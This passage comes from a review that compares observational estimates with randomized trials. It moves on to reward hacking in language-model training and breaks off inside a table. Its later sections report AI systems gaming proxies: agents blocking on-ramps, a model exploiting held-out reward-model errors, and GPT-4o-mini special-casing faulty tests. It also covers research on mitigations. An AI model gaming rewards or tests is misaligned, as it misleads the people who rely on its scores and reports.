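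RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tested the approach on 32 drug trials. Wang and Schneeweiss reported the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. For each trial, the team searched three American insurance databases for patients who had just started one of the trial's two treatments. They matched the groups on more than 100 characteristics and registered each plan publicly before comparing outcomes. The table gives five of the hazard ratios.

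| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| HORIZON | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjustment removed most of the bias for LEADER, and for HORIZON it turned an apparent slight harm into a benefit, as in the trial. It did not remove enough of the bias for SAVOR-TIMI, which had compared a new diabetes drug with a placebo. Insurance records contain no placebos, so the researchers used patients on a much cheaper, older class of drugs. They expected this to leave some confounding by wealth, which insurance claims record poorly. The 95% confidence interval from the records, 0.76 to 0.86, was narrow because the databases were large, and it excluded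 the trial's result.

Across the project, the correlation between the trial results and the database results was 0.82. The database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66% of cases. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers had been able to imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. They chose this split after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the contrast. The overall correlation also depended heavily on a few trials, since removing one or two possible outliers moved it to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

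IMPACT was one of a group of lung-disease trials in which patients had to stop their usual medicines on entering. Patients assigned to the weaker treatment could therefore get worse because they had lost a drug that was helping them. In webinar slides, the FDA (2026) calls this design a "take-away-what-works" trial and notes that 38% of patients in one example had already been on the full triple therapy. Such a trial is hard to imitate with insurance records, which mostly show the effects of starting treatments rather than stopping them.

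Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, examined 29 of the pairs. The gaps between trial and database results were about 1.9 times as large as chance would produce. Three features accounted for nearly all of the excess: treatment that began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record drugs; patients having to stop earlier medicines; and delayed drug effects. This suggests that hidden confounding was not the main problem. But the researchers chose this combination of features from 1,024 possibilities using only 29 data points, so the fit was bound to look good.

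Trials are also an imperfect standard. EINSTEIN DVT and EINSTEIN PE had almost identical designs and tested the same drug against two forms of blood clot. Their hazard ratios were 0.68 and 1.12, respectively, while the corresponding database estimates were 0.75 and 0.67. The team counted EINSTEIN PE as a disagreement, but the trial's result may have been the inaccurate one, by chance.

The average difference between trial and database results was close to zero, but individual pairs varied widely. About 95% of database results should lie within a factor of 1.5 of the trial result. A database hazard ratio of 0.80 would be compatible with a trial result anywhere from 0.54 to 1.18, from a large benefit to a moderate harm. Part of this spread comes from chance in the trials.

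### A wider sample of emulations

RCT-DUPLICATE involved one team, three databases and only drug trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including a few on surgery and medical devices. The correlation between the paired estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely imitated the trial. On average the emulations were neither more nor less favourable than the trials, but in 17% of pairs the two estimates differed by a factor of more than about 1.4.

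This review supports the main finding of RCT-DUPLICATE, that imitating a trial closely improves agreement with it, but gives less support to the three-feature explanation. Forced stopping of earlier medicines was not associated with disagreement, and the best combination of features explained only about 10% of the variation. One reason may be that few of the added pairs had those features.

The patients often differed as well. Two emulations used records of American military veterans, 98.8% of whom were men, to imitate trials in which 66% of patients were men, and both results were far from the trials'. If a drug works differently in men and women, an emulation and its trial could each be right for their own patients. Cancer trials are especially hard to match because they have long lists of entry conditions. According to *Target trial emulation in oncology*, a 2026 review, researchers could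 apply only 228 of 568 such conditions. Of 21 emulations, nine agreed with the trial on both the size of the effect and its statistical significance.

### Facebook's advertising experiments

Advertisers want to know how many customers bought something because of an advertisement. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) reports that most firms do not or cannot measure this by experiment, so they rely on ordinary business data. Facebook lets advertisers withhold a campaign from a random control group, which makes it possible to check estimates from such data against experimental results.

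Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, studied 663 of these experiments, with a median of 7.3 million users each. They first used the control groups to calculate the lift, the percentage by which the ads increased an outcome such as purchases among people who saw them. They then tried to estimate the same lift without the control groups, by comparing users who had seen the ads with eligible users who had not.

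These two groups differ because Facebook uses an automatic auction to choose who sees an ad, and the auction takes into account how likely each user is to respond. People who spend more time online also see more ads and buy more online. To correct for these differences, the researchers used over 5,000 facts about each user, including past purchases and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond.

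They tried two methods, both with deep neural networks. In propensity score matching, a network estimates each user's chance of seeing the ad, and the analyst compares users with similar chances. Double machine learning estimates that chance and also predicts the outcome. The table shows the median lifts.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
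| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser who relied on double machine learning would typically have overestimated the effect on final steps nearly fivefold. For these outcomes, double machine learning was more accurate than the raw comparison in 79% of cases, but it removed at least four-fifths of the error in only 31%.

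Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the methods. Facebook does not keep a full record of each auction, so the analyst cannot see everything that determined who saw an ad. They cite a 2021 advertising study whose author built his own bidding system and recorded every bid. With those records, he accurately recovered the effect that an experiment had measured. This fits the theory that adjustment works only if the analyst has measured the confounders. However, the study used a different method on a different platform, so it does not prove that better records would fix Facebook's estimates.

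### Why the comparisons disagree

Neither Young and Karr's failure rate of 100% nor RCT-DUPLICATE's correlation of 0.82 measures how often a typical observational claim is right, because neither sample is representative. Young and Karr's tally makes observational findings look worthless, but it covers only claims that were tested in trials. Trials are expensive, so researchers tend to run them on striking claims, which stand out from thousands of reported associations partly because chance or bias has exaggerated them. RCT-DUPLICATE makes observational findings look nearly as good as trials, but it selected trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders were visible in insurance records.

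The two collections also contain different kinds of comparison. Someone who takes hormones or vitamins for their long-term health probably looks after themselves in other ways, and few datasets record all of these habits. Two patients with the same disease who start similar drugs are more alike at the outset. The Facebook comparisons, between people who saw an ad and people who didn't, are more like the vitamin studies.

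Another concern is that researchers usually know a trial's result before they imitate it. This was true of every emulation in the 2026 review, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. The review also cites earlier work on 16 observational studies of mortality that were published before the corresponding trials. These studies overestimated the benefits of treatment by a markedly larger amount, but they did not set out to imitate trials, so poorer design may explain some of the gap.

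RCT-DUPLICATE included two emulations finished before the trial results were public, and both agreed with the trials. The agreement with CAROLINA was a real success, with hazard ratios of 0.91 from the records and 0.98 from the trial. The other trial, PRONOUNCE, had a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any reasonable prediction would have agreed with it.

Good agreement on average can hide large differences in individual comparisons. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 earlier reviews and found that observational estimates were typically only 8% lower than those from trials. Yet 43% of individual comparisons showed what the paper classed as an extreme difference. In about 18%, the two estimates pointed in opposite directions and their difference was statistically significant.

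The evidence supports careful study design, because starting follow-up at the right time and comparing similar treatments removed errors that had misled doctors for years. But a reader with one observational result and no trial usually can't tell whether a hidden confounder remains.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Doctors often treat a measurement in the hope of improving the outcome it predicts. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats from the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppressed these extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths.

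The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. Each patient tried the drugs before randomisation, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main comparison. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Most of the additional deaths were from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

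Extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death. That would explain why removing them had no benefit, but not why the death rate was more than twice as high. The drugs also change how electrical signals travel through the heart, which can set off more dangerous rhythms in damaged tissue. Counting extra beats did not detect this effect, so the drugs would have appeared successful in a trial that used the count as its outcome.

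### Inherited variants as natural experiments

A trial like CAST takes years and can harm the people in it. Mendelian randomisation sometimes gives an early indication of the result from existing data. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random. If a genetic variant raises the level of some substance in the blood, people who inherit it are in effect randomly assigned to higher levels from conception. Researchers can check whether they get a disease more or less often than people without it.

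The variant serves as an instrument, like the randomly posted reminder letters in the section on theory, and the same assumptions apply. Ancestry can influence both the variant and the disease, because each may be more common in some populations than in others. Many genes also have several effects, so the variant may affect the disease by a route other than the substance, and researchers cannot fully rule this out. Even if the assumptions hold, the result describes the effect of a lifelong difference in the substance, and a drug started at 60 may have a smaller effect.

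The best-known example concerns HDL, the "good" cholesterol. People with high levels of it have fewer heart attacks. In a 2012 *Lancet* paper, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a genetic variant that raises HDL but has little effect on other blood fats. Based on the ordinary correlation, carriers would be expected to have a 13% lower risk of heart attack. But when the researchers compared about 21,000 people who had had heart attacks with 95,000 who had not, the odds ratio for carriers was 0.99, or practically no difference. A similar analysis of LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, did link genetically higher levels to more heart attacks.

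Drug companies had meanwhile developed drugs that raise HDL by blocking a protein called CETP. Torcetrapib raised it by 72%, but its trial ended early, in 2006, after 93 deaths in the treated group and 59 in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, so its failure did not settle whether HDL itself protects the heart. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by at least 30% and had no effect on heart disease. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and also had no benefit. Trials of niacin, an older drug that raises HDL, found no clear benefit when patients added it to statins.

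Anacetrapib was a partial exception. It doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events by 9% in a trial of over 30,000 people, but it also lowered LDL and other non-HDL cholesterol by about enough to explain the benefit. For evacetrapib and anacetrapib, the genetic evidence did come before the trial results, which were published in 2017, five years after the genetic study.

### Genetic support for drug targets

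We can learn little from one success or failure about how useful genetic evidence is in general. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, collected 29,476 pairs from across drug development, each made up of a drug's target gene and the disease the drug was meant to treat. They counted a pair as genetically supported if earlier studies had linked the gene to that disease or a very similar one. Supported pairs were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from the first phase of human trials to the market.

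This is a looser test than Mendelian randomisation, because it ignores whether the drug pushes the gene's activity in the helpful direction. The ratio was higher, at 3.7, for rare diseases caused by a single gene, where researchers can be surer which gene matters. Genetic support made the most difference in the second and third phases, when trials test whether a drug works. We would expect this if the genetic links are often causal. Minikel and Nelson (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, found that a drug was twice as likely to have a given side effect if genetic studies had linked its target to a similar trait.

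Even with a ratio of 2.6, most supported programmes still fail. If 10 in 100 unsupported programmes succeed, 26 in 100 supported ones would. The ratio also doesn't mean that most genes linked to a disease make good targets. Recent studies linked another 645 genes to type 2 diabetes, and only two of them were targets of drugs already on the market.

The comparison is also observational, so drug programmes with genetic support may differ from the rest in other ways. Most of the genetic evidence emerged after the programmes had begun. Discussing earlier estimates of this kind, *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes that it remains unclear how much using genetic evidence to choose targets would raise future success rates.

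The size of the ratio also depends on the records used. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, obtained a ratio of 2.63 with the commercial database that Minikel and colleagues had used and 2.92 with a carefully curated public one. When they pooled several public registries, the ratio fell to 1.52. The pooled data listed many more diseases per drug and had a much higher overall success rate (36% instead of 14%), which limits how high the ratio can be.

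Finding the right gene is also difficult, because most disease-linked variants lie outside genes. Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery*, compared three ways of choosing the gene, using the outcomes of 992 past target–disease pairs. The simplest is to pick the gene nearest to the variant. The odds of approval were 3.8 times as high for targets chosen this way as for other targets in the same regions. A machine-learning score that combines several kinds of evidence did about equally well, with an odds ratio of 3.4.

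The third method looks for a gene whose activity appears to vary with the same variant as the disease. It did not predict approval, although it sounds the closest to a causal test. Of the 34 targets picked by this method but not by the nearest-gene rule, only one led to an approved drug. The nearest-gene rule may have had an advantage because companies have often used it to choose targets, although Ji and colleagues tried to correct for this.

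## Reward hacking: what happens when a learned score is optimised

Developers who train a language model against a reward model take the same kind of risk as the doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats. The reward model predicts human judgements from features of an answer, and training changes those features, so a score that was accurate for past answers can become useless.

### A worked example with answer length

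Suppose a chatbot answers the same question many times. The quality of its answers, C, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and people score each answer at 2C. The reward model cannot observe C, but it has two clues: a noisy measure of quality, such as how many of the answer's claims pass a quick check, and the answer's length. Each clue equals C plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Better answers tend to be longer in this example because they cover more, but adding words does not improve an answer.

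The most accurate predictor gives both clues the same weight:

predicted reward = 2/3 × reading + 2/3 × length

The clues are equally noisy, and adding them cancels some of the noise. The predictions correlate at 0.82 with people's judgements. If all the quantities follow bell curves, the reward model picks the better of two answers about 80% of the time, and it would do equally well on held-out answers from the same chatbot.

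If training teaches the chatbot to add 9 units of padding to every answer, the predicted reward rises by 2/3 × 9 = 6, which is 3.7 times its standard deviation among the original answers, but quality does not change. Like the hospital drug's coefficient, the weight on length was right for forecasting but wrong as an estimate of the effect of lengthening an answer.

The weight on length does harm only if something other than quality changes the length. Suppose the developer leaves the chatbot unchanged, has it write 100 answers and shows the user the one with the highest predicted reward, a method called best-of-n sampling. On average, that answer has a predicted reward of 4.1, and people would also judge it at 4.1, because length is still good evidence of quality among answers written in the usual way. Best-of-n sampling only uses the length it observes (seeing), whereas padding changes the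 length (doing).

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart gave his name to the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also chooses lucky noise. If the developer had simply added the reading and the length, an answer with a total of 6 would deserve a judgement of only 4 on average. The top scorer would still be the best bet.
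- Extremal: a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. A two-page answer may usually be better than a one-page answer, but a 100-page answer is useless.
- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Padding is an example, and so were most of the drugs that raised HDL cholesterol.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal manipulates the measure, as when competitors tune their entries to a leaderboard's scoring formula.

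Only the causal type is spurious correlation in the sense used here, but the types often occur together. Nine units of length is more than six standard deviations, so the padded answers are also extreme. For answers that extreme, a simple formula keeps adding reward at the same rate, while a neural network might give almost any score.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Ideally, designers would use what Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) called an unhackable proxy, one that no change of policy can raise while lowering the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider this condition too strict to be useful, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward satisfies it.

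The reason is that a policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each combination of situation and action, weighted by how often the policy produces that combination. Unless two rewards differ only by scaling and an added constant, some shift in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. In the length example, the chatbot could replace some short, good answers with longer and slightly worse ones. The result assumes that the agent can produce any mix of behaviour. If it has only a few policies to choose from, an imperfect proxy might rank them all correctly.

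Laidlaw and colleagues propose a weaker condition, based on how people choose proxies. A designer pictures typical behaviour and picks a number that tracks the goal under that behaviour. Formally, a proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. A proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy.

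One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the drivers stuck on the ramps could not get to work.

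The requirement that r be positive excludes numbers that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The definition also counts a policy as reward hacking only if it does worse than the base policy, which is a debatable threshold. The padding chatbot does not count, because its answers are exactly as good as before, but it would if readers disliked the padding even slightly. An agent that improved a little on a poor base policy would not count either, even if the proxy had led it far from the best policy.

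### How far a policy can safely move

The correlation r limits how much true reward an optimiser can lose while its proxy score rises. First put both rewards on a standard scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Then split the proxy into two parts:

proxy = r × true reward + remainder

Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². When the policy changes, the proxy's gain is r times the true gain plus any rise in the average remainder. The risk is that optimising the proxy raises the remainder instead of the true reward.

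The possible rise in the remainder depends on how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures this. For every situation and action, take the change in frequency, square it, divide by the base policy's frequency, and add up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, the average remainder can rise by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Rearranging gives

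true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Laidlaw and colleagues prove exactly this bound, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If the new policy ever does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter version:

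true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

The length example shows how conservative these guarantees are, because we constructed it and so know the true gain. With best-of-n sampling, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

| Answers to choose from | Proxy gain | True gain | Guaranteed by the 2024 bound | Guaranteed by the 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
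| 16 | 1.77 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.05 | −1.89 | −1.74 |

The true gain keeps growing, but both bounds fall to zero at about 25 answers. They must hold for the worst true reward that has the same correlation with the proxy, and the true reward in this example is far from that worst case. The newer bound guarantees larger gains, but only for policies where the older one also guarantees a gain, because the two always reach zero at the same point. For 9 units of padding, χ² is about 10³⁵, and both bounds correctly guarantee nothing.

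To use the bound, a developer needs to know r, which requires measuring the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Even then, the bound may not help. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a better policy exists but no policy can raise the guaranteed gain above zero.

### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in the traffic simulator and four other environments:

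- In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets the level of restrictions. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin to patients. The proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health.
- In a language-model test, the agent writes answers. A small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the truth.
- In a simple grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

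In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone produced an agent worse than the base policy. The researchers also trained agents with a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
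|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Developers of language models commonly use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which compares the actions the trained policy and the base policy choose in each situation. This was not enough in the diabetes simulator. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in every choice, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares the situations the two policies reach captures this drift. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer and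 stops.

The χ² penalty is also much harsher on behaviour that is rare in the base model. If 1% of a trained model's answers are a piece of nonsense that the base model would have produced a million times less often, this adds about 0.14 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to χ².

These results support the idea that reward hacking comes from leaving the region where the proxy was reliable. But they overstate how well a developer could do, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. Staying near a poor base policy also limited performance in the pandemic test, where the agent trained on the true reward did far better than any of the penalised agents. The larger reward model in the language-model test was only a stand-in for human judgement, and the researchers did not train an agent on it because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.

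### Training for the worst case, or collecting new judgements

Liu and colleagues treat the true reward as unknown. Their method considers every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and trains the policy to do better under it. The resulting objective is similar to the χ² penalty. In a second version, the designer lists the features that the true reward may depend on, such as speed and commuting time, and the method searches only over their weights.

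In the same family of environments, both versions had better worst-case rewards than the earlier χ² method, but they were trained to improve that quantity, so the test favoured them. On the true reward, they were competitive with the earlier method. The version with listed features lost its advantage when the true reward included features missing from the list. Liu and colleagues had no principled way to choose r either. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for glucose.

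They also found that the earlier method trained one of its neural networks too little. This network estimates how unusual each action is compared with the base policy, because χ² cannot be calculated exactly in a large environment. Under the original training procedure, agents still visited situations that the base policy never reached, and training the network more reduced these visits. The safeguard against one learned score therefore depends on another, which may be least accurate for the rare behaviour it is supposed to detect.

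Developers can collect new data on the behaviour the agent has learned, instead of keeping the agent close to old data. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) do this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They train an agent on a hand-written proxy, then ask for comparisons between its behaviour and that of a safe reference policy. They use these comparisons to learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy scored too highly. They then retrain the agent and repeat the process.

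For the padding chatbot, such comparisons would quickly show that people do not value the extra length. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a formula based on the true reward generated those comparisons, and real people might not notice a subtler exploit.

### Length, format and agreement

Reward models for chatbots do learn to reward features like the length in the example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence. In one study, answers grew longer during training, and length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement. Reward models that score each step of a solution also gave higher scores to longer steps when the logic was the same. Formatting and an authoritative tone can raise scores too.

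A reward model could similarly learn to favour agreement with the user, simply because users are often right and answers that agree with them are therefore often correct. The survey describes a test of 12 language models in which the larger ones agreed with users' mistaken beliefs more often. This may be because they are better at inferring what the user believes.

But people may also rate an answer higher because it agrees with them, or because its length makes it look thorough. Agreement and length would then cause higher ratings, and a reward model that learned this would not be mistaking a correlation for a cause. The error would be in using ratings as a proxy for quality, and better causal analysis of the same ratings would not remove it. To find out how much each explanation matters, researchers could pad randomly chosen answers and see whether their ratings rise.

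Fokoué suggests something similar, assigning answer templates at random and using them as an instrument to estimate how quality affects people's preferences. But a template is probably not a valid instrument, because it changes the format, which may itself sway the raters. Random templates are better suited to measuring how much format affects those preferences.

Wang and colleagues also describe research on overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising during training while true quality levels off and then falls. The pattern also appears in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they call the decline a structural guarantee, since the penalised agents of Laidlaw and colleagues improved on the base policy in most environments. In the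 length example, quality would fall only if padding replaced useful content.

### What it means to remove the effect of length

Several research groups have tried to make reward models ignore spurious features. The length example shows that "ignoring" a feature can mean two different things.

| Reward model | Formula | Picks the better answer | Effect of 9 units of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both clues | 2/3 × reading + 2/3 × length | 80% | +6 |
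| Leaves out length | reading | 75% | 0 |
| Scores uncorrelated with length | 2/3 × reading − 1/3 × length | 63% | −3 |

Leaving out length makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary answers, but padding an answer no longer raises its score. The third model meets a similar-sounding condition, that its scores have no correlation with length in the original data. Because better answers are longer in those data, the model can meet this condition only by penalising length. It is much less accurate, and a chatbot trained on it would learn to write answers that are too short. A lack of correlation is the right goal only if length and quality are unrelated in the data.

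In 2025, *Beyond Reward Hacking* proposed a causal reward model that penalises dependence on chosen features, such as length or agreement. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, developers have to name these features in advance and can't easily anticipate everything a language model might exploit. The penalty can also produce the third model in the table if it compares scores across the short and long answers that happen to be in the data.

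### Crome: naming the good features instead

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that trains a reward model using a list of features that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It does not need a list of spurious features. A language model draws up the list, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one feature at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

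A rewrite that adds facts often makes the answer longer, so these pairs could still teach the reward model to favour length. Crome therefore also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions. Both answers are then irrelevant, so training teaches the reward model to score them equally, whatever their length or style.

With one 9-billion-parameter base model, Crome chose the better answer in 87.8% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test. With the same base model, an ordinary reward model scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also uses altered data, scored 82.5%. The largest improvements were in safety and reasoning. On ordinary chat, Crome did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six combinations of base model and training method.

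Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether harmless changes to the text, such as paraphrases or irrelevant additions, made the models less accurate. Crome was the most accurate for 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% from the ordinary test to the altered one, not much less than RRM's 21.5%. Most of its lead on the altered text came from its higher accuracy on the ordinary test.

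The best evidence that Crome helps under optimisation comes from best-of-n sampling, where a larger n gives the reward model more chances to pick a bad answer that happens to score well. With 32 candidates, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. With four candidates, the figures were 28% and 14%. Crome's advantage did not shrink as n grew. But GPT-4 may share some of the biases that Crome is supposed to remove, and best-of-n sampling puts less pressure on a reward model than training does.

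Crome's guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The language model must list the right features, and each rewrite must change only the intended one. The supporting theorem also assumes that spurious features are not consequences of the good ones, which is false in the length example because quality affects length. The unrelated questions are meant to deal with this, but they teach the reward model only that length is worthless in irrelevant answers. A flexible model could learn that and still reward length in relevant ones.

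### CausalRM: separating features automatically

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, needs no list of either kind. A language model turns each answer into numbers, which CausalRM splits into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. The reward depends only on the causal part. A second predictor uses the non-causal part to predict people's preferences, and training alters that part until the predictor fails. Training also requires the two parts together to preserve the original information, and penalises the causal part for storing more than it needs.

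The gains on held-out comparisons were small. CausalRM picked the better answer in 70.1% of mathematics pairs and 72.3% of dialogue pairs, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for an ordinary reward model. The differences were larger after researchers used the reward models to train language models to solve mathematics problems:

| Reward model used in training | Held-out pairs correct | Problems solved after training |
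|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM and GoalRM are earlier attempts to filter irrelevant information out of reward models. InfoRM's accuracy on held-out pairs was less than two points below that of the ordinary reward model. Yet the language model trained with InfoRM solved far fewer problems than the starting model, and the reward InfoRM predicted for it drifted away from its true score. This is strong evidence that held-out accuracy does not show how a reward model will behave under optimisation.

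The researchers also planted a spurious feature by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. Compared with training on unaltered data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's fell by 1.7. The researchers describe this as a test of sycophancy, but a stock phrase is a much simpler feature than agreement with a user's mistaken belief.

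It is not clear why CausalRM resists the phrase. The phrase predicted the training preferences well, so the training objective should have kept it in the causal part. The designers named the parts "causal" and "non-causal" for what they hope each will contain. The method's success must depend partly on the network's inductive bias, which may not help with other features.

In another test, CausalRM's average score barely changed with answer length, whereas other reward models tended to give longer mathematical answers lower scores. This is reasonable evidence that CausalRM depends less on length, because the test used only preferred answers, which partly holds quality constant. A steady average is not always a good sign, as the third model in the length example shows.

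### Exploits that go beyond the training examples

A language model trained to exploit some of a reward model's errors can also exploit others, so correcting the errors one at a time may not be enough. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors, and it also exploited the other five, which had appeared only in the documents.

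The model's training included no examples of the five held-out exploits scoring highly, so it cannot have learned them as further correlations with reward. It seems to have combined a general tendency to do what reward models favour with its knowledge of what they favour. The researchers built the model to have this tendency, so the experiment shows that such generalisation is possible but does not measure how often it arises in ordinary training.

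Correct labels do not always prevent a tendency to hack either. Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write code that treated the faulty case as an exception. They then did the following:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it did so 28% of the time.
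2. They kept only honest solutions, which ignored the faulty test, and checked them by hand.
3. They trained the model on these solutions and the reasoning that led to them, but removed the instruction to pass the tests at any cost.

After training, the model special-cased its code more often on new problems of the same kind, even though every final answer in its training data had been honest. Special-casing became less common when the researchers left the original instruction in the training data.

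The likely cause is the reasoning in the training examples, which had been shaped by the instruction. Azarbal and colleagues had filtered only the answers. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, and about a third contained a stated intention to pass them, even though the code that followed was honest. With the instruction removed, the model learned to produce reasoning about passing tests without being told to.

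The researchers repeated the test by training other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o then hacked more often. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini started with high rates and hacked less often afterwards, but still more often than when the instruction stayed in the training data. The researchers think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models hack rewards today. They studied a single programming task, and the final training set contained only 146 examples.

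*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that, without any change to the reward, swapping the instructions in the opposite direction between generating answers and training on them made models less likely to learn to deceive, write code only to pass tests, or put known evaluation metrics ahead of sound work.

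## Held-out experiments: testing predictions against new interventions

InfoRM, the reward model that made a language model worse at mathematics, had looked nearly normal when tested on held-out answers. A stricter test checks a model's predictions against the results of interventions that were not in its training data. Molecular biologists can now produce thousands of such results by switching off genes one at a time and recording how cells respond.

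### Four kinds of hold-out

Developers use the term "held-out" for tests of very different strength. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| What the developer holds out | What the test can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
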